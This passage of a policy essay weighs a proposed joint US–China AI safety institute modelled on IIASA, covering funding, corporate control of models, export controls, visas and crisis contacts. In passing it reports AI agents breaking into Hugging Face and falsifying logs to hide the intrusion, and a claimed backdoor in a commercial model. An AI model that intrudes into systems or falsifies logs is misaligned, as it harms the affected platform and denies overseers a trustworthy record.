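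The two governments also support separate groupings. China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, and Xiao reports that some people in Washington see it as a response to Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on technology supply chains. An institute that grew out of either would start with one side as its sponsor. Singapore has a better claim to be neutral, because in 2025 it hosted the conference where researchers from both countries agreed on priorities for AI safety.

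The cost depends on what the institute does. The $3 million a year that IIASA's planners had in mind in 1970 would be roughly $25 million today. If renting an advanced AI chip cost $2 an hour, a server with eight chips would cost about $140,000 a year and could run many open models for testing. A thousand chips for training experiments would cost $17.5 million a year, or 70 per cent of the budget. Private foundations could probably fund an institute that tests models, but one that runs training experiments would need money from governments or companies. Governments can stop paying quickly, as IIASA's history shows.

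### Companies hold the models and the people

IIASA could get most of the experts it needed from universities, academies and industry. But a few companies have much of the knowledge about the most capable AI systems, and they also own the models and many of the computers. Xiao describes the resulting "expertise-authority gap" between the companies, universities and specialized safety groups that have much of the knowledge and the governments that have the power to make policy and manage crises.

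An academy cannot order a company to lend its researchers or open its models. The incident channel has the same difficulty. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one country notifies the other.

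Companies would also compete with the institute for staff. Salary supplements and good colleagues helped IIASA recruit and could help the institute too, but a scientist who leaves a leading laboratory loses access to its newest models. That loss may matter more than pay to someone who studies how the most capable systems fail.

The best reply is that open models have become very good. Xiao describes Silicon Valley's shock in 2026 when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which showed how close open models had come to the best American ones. Xiao also reports that an open model from another Chinese company, Z.ai, helped contain the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Researchers can therefore do serious work without needing a company to lend them its models. This depends on Chinese companies continuing to release their best models, which no charter could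 guarantee.

Companies could also take part without joining. They could lend employees for a few months, run the institute's tests on their own models, or give money with no say over the results. IIASA began accepting such money in 1979, when American companies paid for some of its research. Competing companies may even prefer an academic partner to a rival. But companies could withdraw whenever a result embarrassed them, so they should not provide most of the budget.

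### When the subject itself is strategic

IIASA's founders were able to exclude strategic subjects such as nuclear weapons. AI is harder to divide this way because the same model can write software for a hospital and find weaknesses in a power grid. In June 2026 the Trump administration issued an order and a memorandum that, by Xiao's account, treat AI safety and security as matters of national security. American officials could therefore regard the whole field as strategic.

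Competition makes this worse. Chris McGuire, a former official on the National Security Council, argues that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A country in either position has reason to consider how every exchange would affect the race.

IIASA also worked with strategic technology. Its Soviet scientists used Western computers despite the embargo, and Häfele's energy team studied fast breeder reactors, whose fuel can have military uses. The founders excluded military questions and secret data but not every technology that an army could use. An AI institute could do the same by admitting only research on published models and methods.

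This answer is only partly convincing. IIASA used computers as tools for studying subjects such as energy or forests, but an AI institute would study the computer systems themselves, and understanding them better could be an advantage. Some of the most useful questions would also be off limits. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that nobody has yet worked out enough concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. A joint study of such scenarios might prevent a disaster, but it would break the rule that kept IIASA out of trouble. During the Cold War, scientists studied nuclear winter through looser networks for much the same reason.

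### Export controls, visas and fear of the consequences

American officials are now trying to close the kind of gap in export controls that let Soviet scientists use Western computers in Austria. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports. The rules are meant to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in other countries' data centres.

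The rules affect the choice of host country. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, they require licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempt companies based in the United States. An institute in Singapore might therefore need American permission to buy its own chips. It could perhaps rent them from an American company, but the company would control the computers and might have to cut off the institute's Chinese staff. It is unclear whether the rules would treat a Chinese scientist employed by an international institute as a Chinese user.

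An institute could reduce this problem by using older equipment, which would still run many open models. The Trump administration has licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China itself, so it might also allow their use at an institute in a neutral country.

Export controls can apply to knowledge as well as machines. Under the American "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreigner can count as exporting it to that person's country. The rule generally does not cover published information, so an institute that used only public material would avoid much of the difficulty. Its staff would still need to be careful in conversation, since an American who had worked at a leading laboratory might know unpublished information.

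Scientists may also stay away even if no law forbids them to come. Xiao says they need to be able to disagree openly without causing political or legal trouble for themselves or their employers, or making their future travel harder. With a neutral host country, Chinese and American staff wouldn't need visas from each other's governments for their daily work. But a neutral host could do little to help an American who later applied for a sensitive government job, or a Chinese scientist who later needed a visa for a conference in California.

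Xiao recommends meeting online or in third countries. Written assurances from both governments could also state in advance which subjects, equipment and kinds of contact were acceptable, and promise that taking part would not count against anyone. A later government could break the promise, but clear rules would still help universities and companies decide whether to let their staff take part. Clearer export rules were among the changes that came before the American government's return to IIASA.

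The United States and China are suspicious of each other. In 2026 China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, and the Chinese company Alibaba banned its staff from using it. The White House has accused Chinese organizations of stealing American technology on an industrial scale. Whether or not these accusations are true, a joint institute would need software that both sides could inspect.

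### Six years is a long time in AI

Nearly six years passed between Bundy's appointment and the signing of IIASA's charter. If talks on an AI institute began in January 2027 and went at the same pace, the founders would sign in late 2032. AI changed a great deal in the 28 months between the last official talks under Joe Biden and the first under Trump. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best Western ones, and Anthropic withheld a model because hackers could have exploited it. Nearly 700 AI agents broke into Hugging Face and tried to hide this by falsifying logs.

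Much of IIASA's delay had causes that need not recur, such as the dispute over East Germany's status. The founders of an AI safety institute could reuse IIASA's nongovernmental form, and several academies have decades of experience with it. But Taiwan's status could cause a similar dispute. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so some members might want its scientists to take part, and Beijing could object to any arrangement that implied that Taiwan was a country. The founders could avoid this at first by inviting only a few members.

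They could also begin without a building or a charter. Two existing academies could sponsor one project, with a team in each country and a few weeks of joint work in a third. IIASA's programme for young scientists started with ten people, and the acid rain team had a model to show negotiators within about a year of starting. These examples suggest that a group can move quickly once it has people, money and a specific problem.

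But a small network would lack some of what made IIASA useful. Vaupel and Yashin met because they worked in the same place; nobody had assigned them to a joint project. A network also has no director who can move money to a new problem, and either side can leave by not renewing a grant. People who want an institute could sensibly start with a network, but they might never get further, especially if the first project went well enough for officials to feel they had done their part.

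The institute would also have to choose research that stays useful after individual models are replaced. A score for one chatbot may be useless within a year, but a good way of detecting whether a model has seen the test questions could work for several generations of models. Staff would still need to test old methods on new models regularly. Fixed-term contracts would help, because they would keep bringing in people with recent outside experience.

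### Respectability without results

Even if the founders overcame all of this, a sceptic could still argue that the institute would make both governments look responsible without making AI safer. Its scientists would publish sensible reports and ministers would mention them in speeches, but companies would go on releasing the same models. Governments might even use the institute as an excuse to delay laws regulating those companies.

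Some evidence supports this view. Singer and colleagues think Beijing probably backs the Chinese association mainly because it wants to take part in global discussions. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump set up the September dialogue with Xi while saying he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In November, three days after the new chip rules, the two leaders promised more cooperation on AI. McGuire suggests that even the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that US–China relations allow.

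IIASA's record also supports the sceptics. McDonald found little evidence that what individuals learned there systematically reached policymakers, and Darst argued that Moscow only "projected cooperativeness" on acid rain. The China Focus essay reports a similar gap today, with no mechanism for the Brookings–Tsinghua glossary to influence official American standards, although it considers the glossary more precise than the government's own terms.

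IIASA's acid rain model also shows why it is hard to judge such work early. The model shaped the second sulphur protocol, but governments had signed the first one nine years earlier without using it, and a critic could fairly have called it irrelevant then. However, the acid rain negotiators already had a convention and a series of treaties to write. No comparable process exists for AI, and AI researchers may not have nine years to wait for one.

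The founders could make the institute harder to use just for show by agreeing in advance what would count as a result, such as a developer changing a test, delaying a release or fixing a fault because of the institute's work. If there were no such results after three years, members would have a good reason to stop funding it. Governments that mainly wanted good publicity would probably resist such an agreement.

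### Contacts before a crisis

The strongest case for a joint body may not depend on its research. Xiao warns that a technical failure could look like a deliberate attack, and that officials might have little time or information to tell the difference. Kyle Chan of Brookings gives the example of an AI system that accidentally carries out a cyberattack and shuts down a hospital.

If an agent built by an American company did this in Guangzhou, Washington would use the new channel to say it was an accident, but it would say the same if the attack were deliberate. The Chinese government would have to decide within hours whether to believe it. A Chinese scientist who had spent a year testing similar agents with American colleagues could examine the records and judge whether they looked like a known kind of failure. The scientist might also know whom to ask for missing details. This would be especially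 useful if the agent had falsified its logs, as the agents at Hugging Face did.

An official channel can convey the message but cannot give its recipients that experience. Triolo expects the channel to remain useful when relations are tense, if both sides can protect sensitive information. Even McGuire, who expects little from the talks, thinks they could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence.

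IIASA's history offers only indirect support for the idea that contacts between scientists could help in a crisis. Scientists stayed in touch for years after working together there, and the institute kept Soviet and American researchers in contact through the bad relations of the early 1980s, but there is no known case in which those contacts helped to end a crisis. Scientists may also be hard to reach in an emergency, or forbidden to talk to the other side just when they are needed.

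Standing contacts would not require an institute the size of IIASA. Xiao proposes starting with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies and building from there. A few dozen researchers who met every year and worked on a common problem could add technical knowledge at modest cost. They would need officials at home who knew them and would take their calls. Bundy and Gvishiani could reach a president and a premier, but neither government has yet said publicly who will respond on the new channel.
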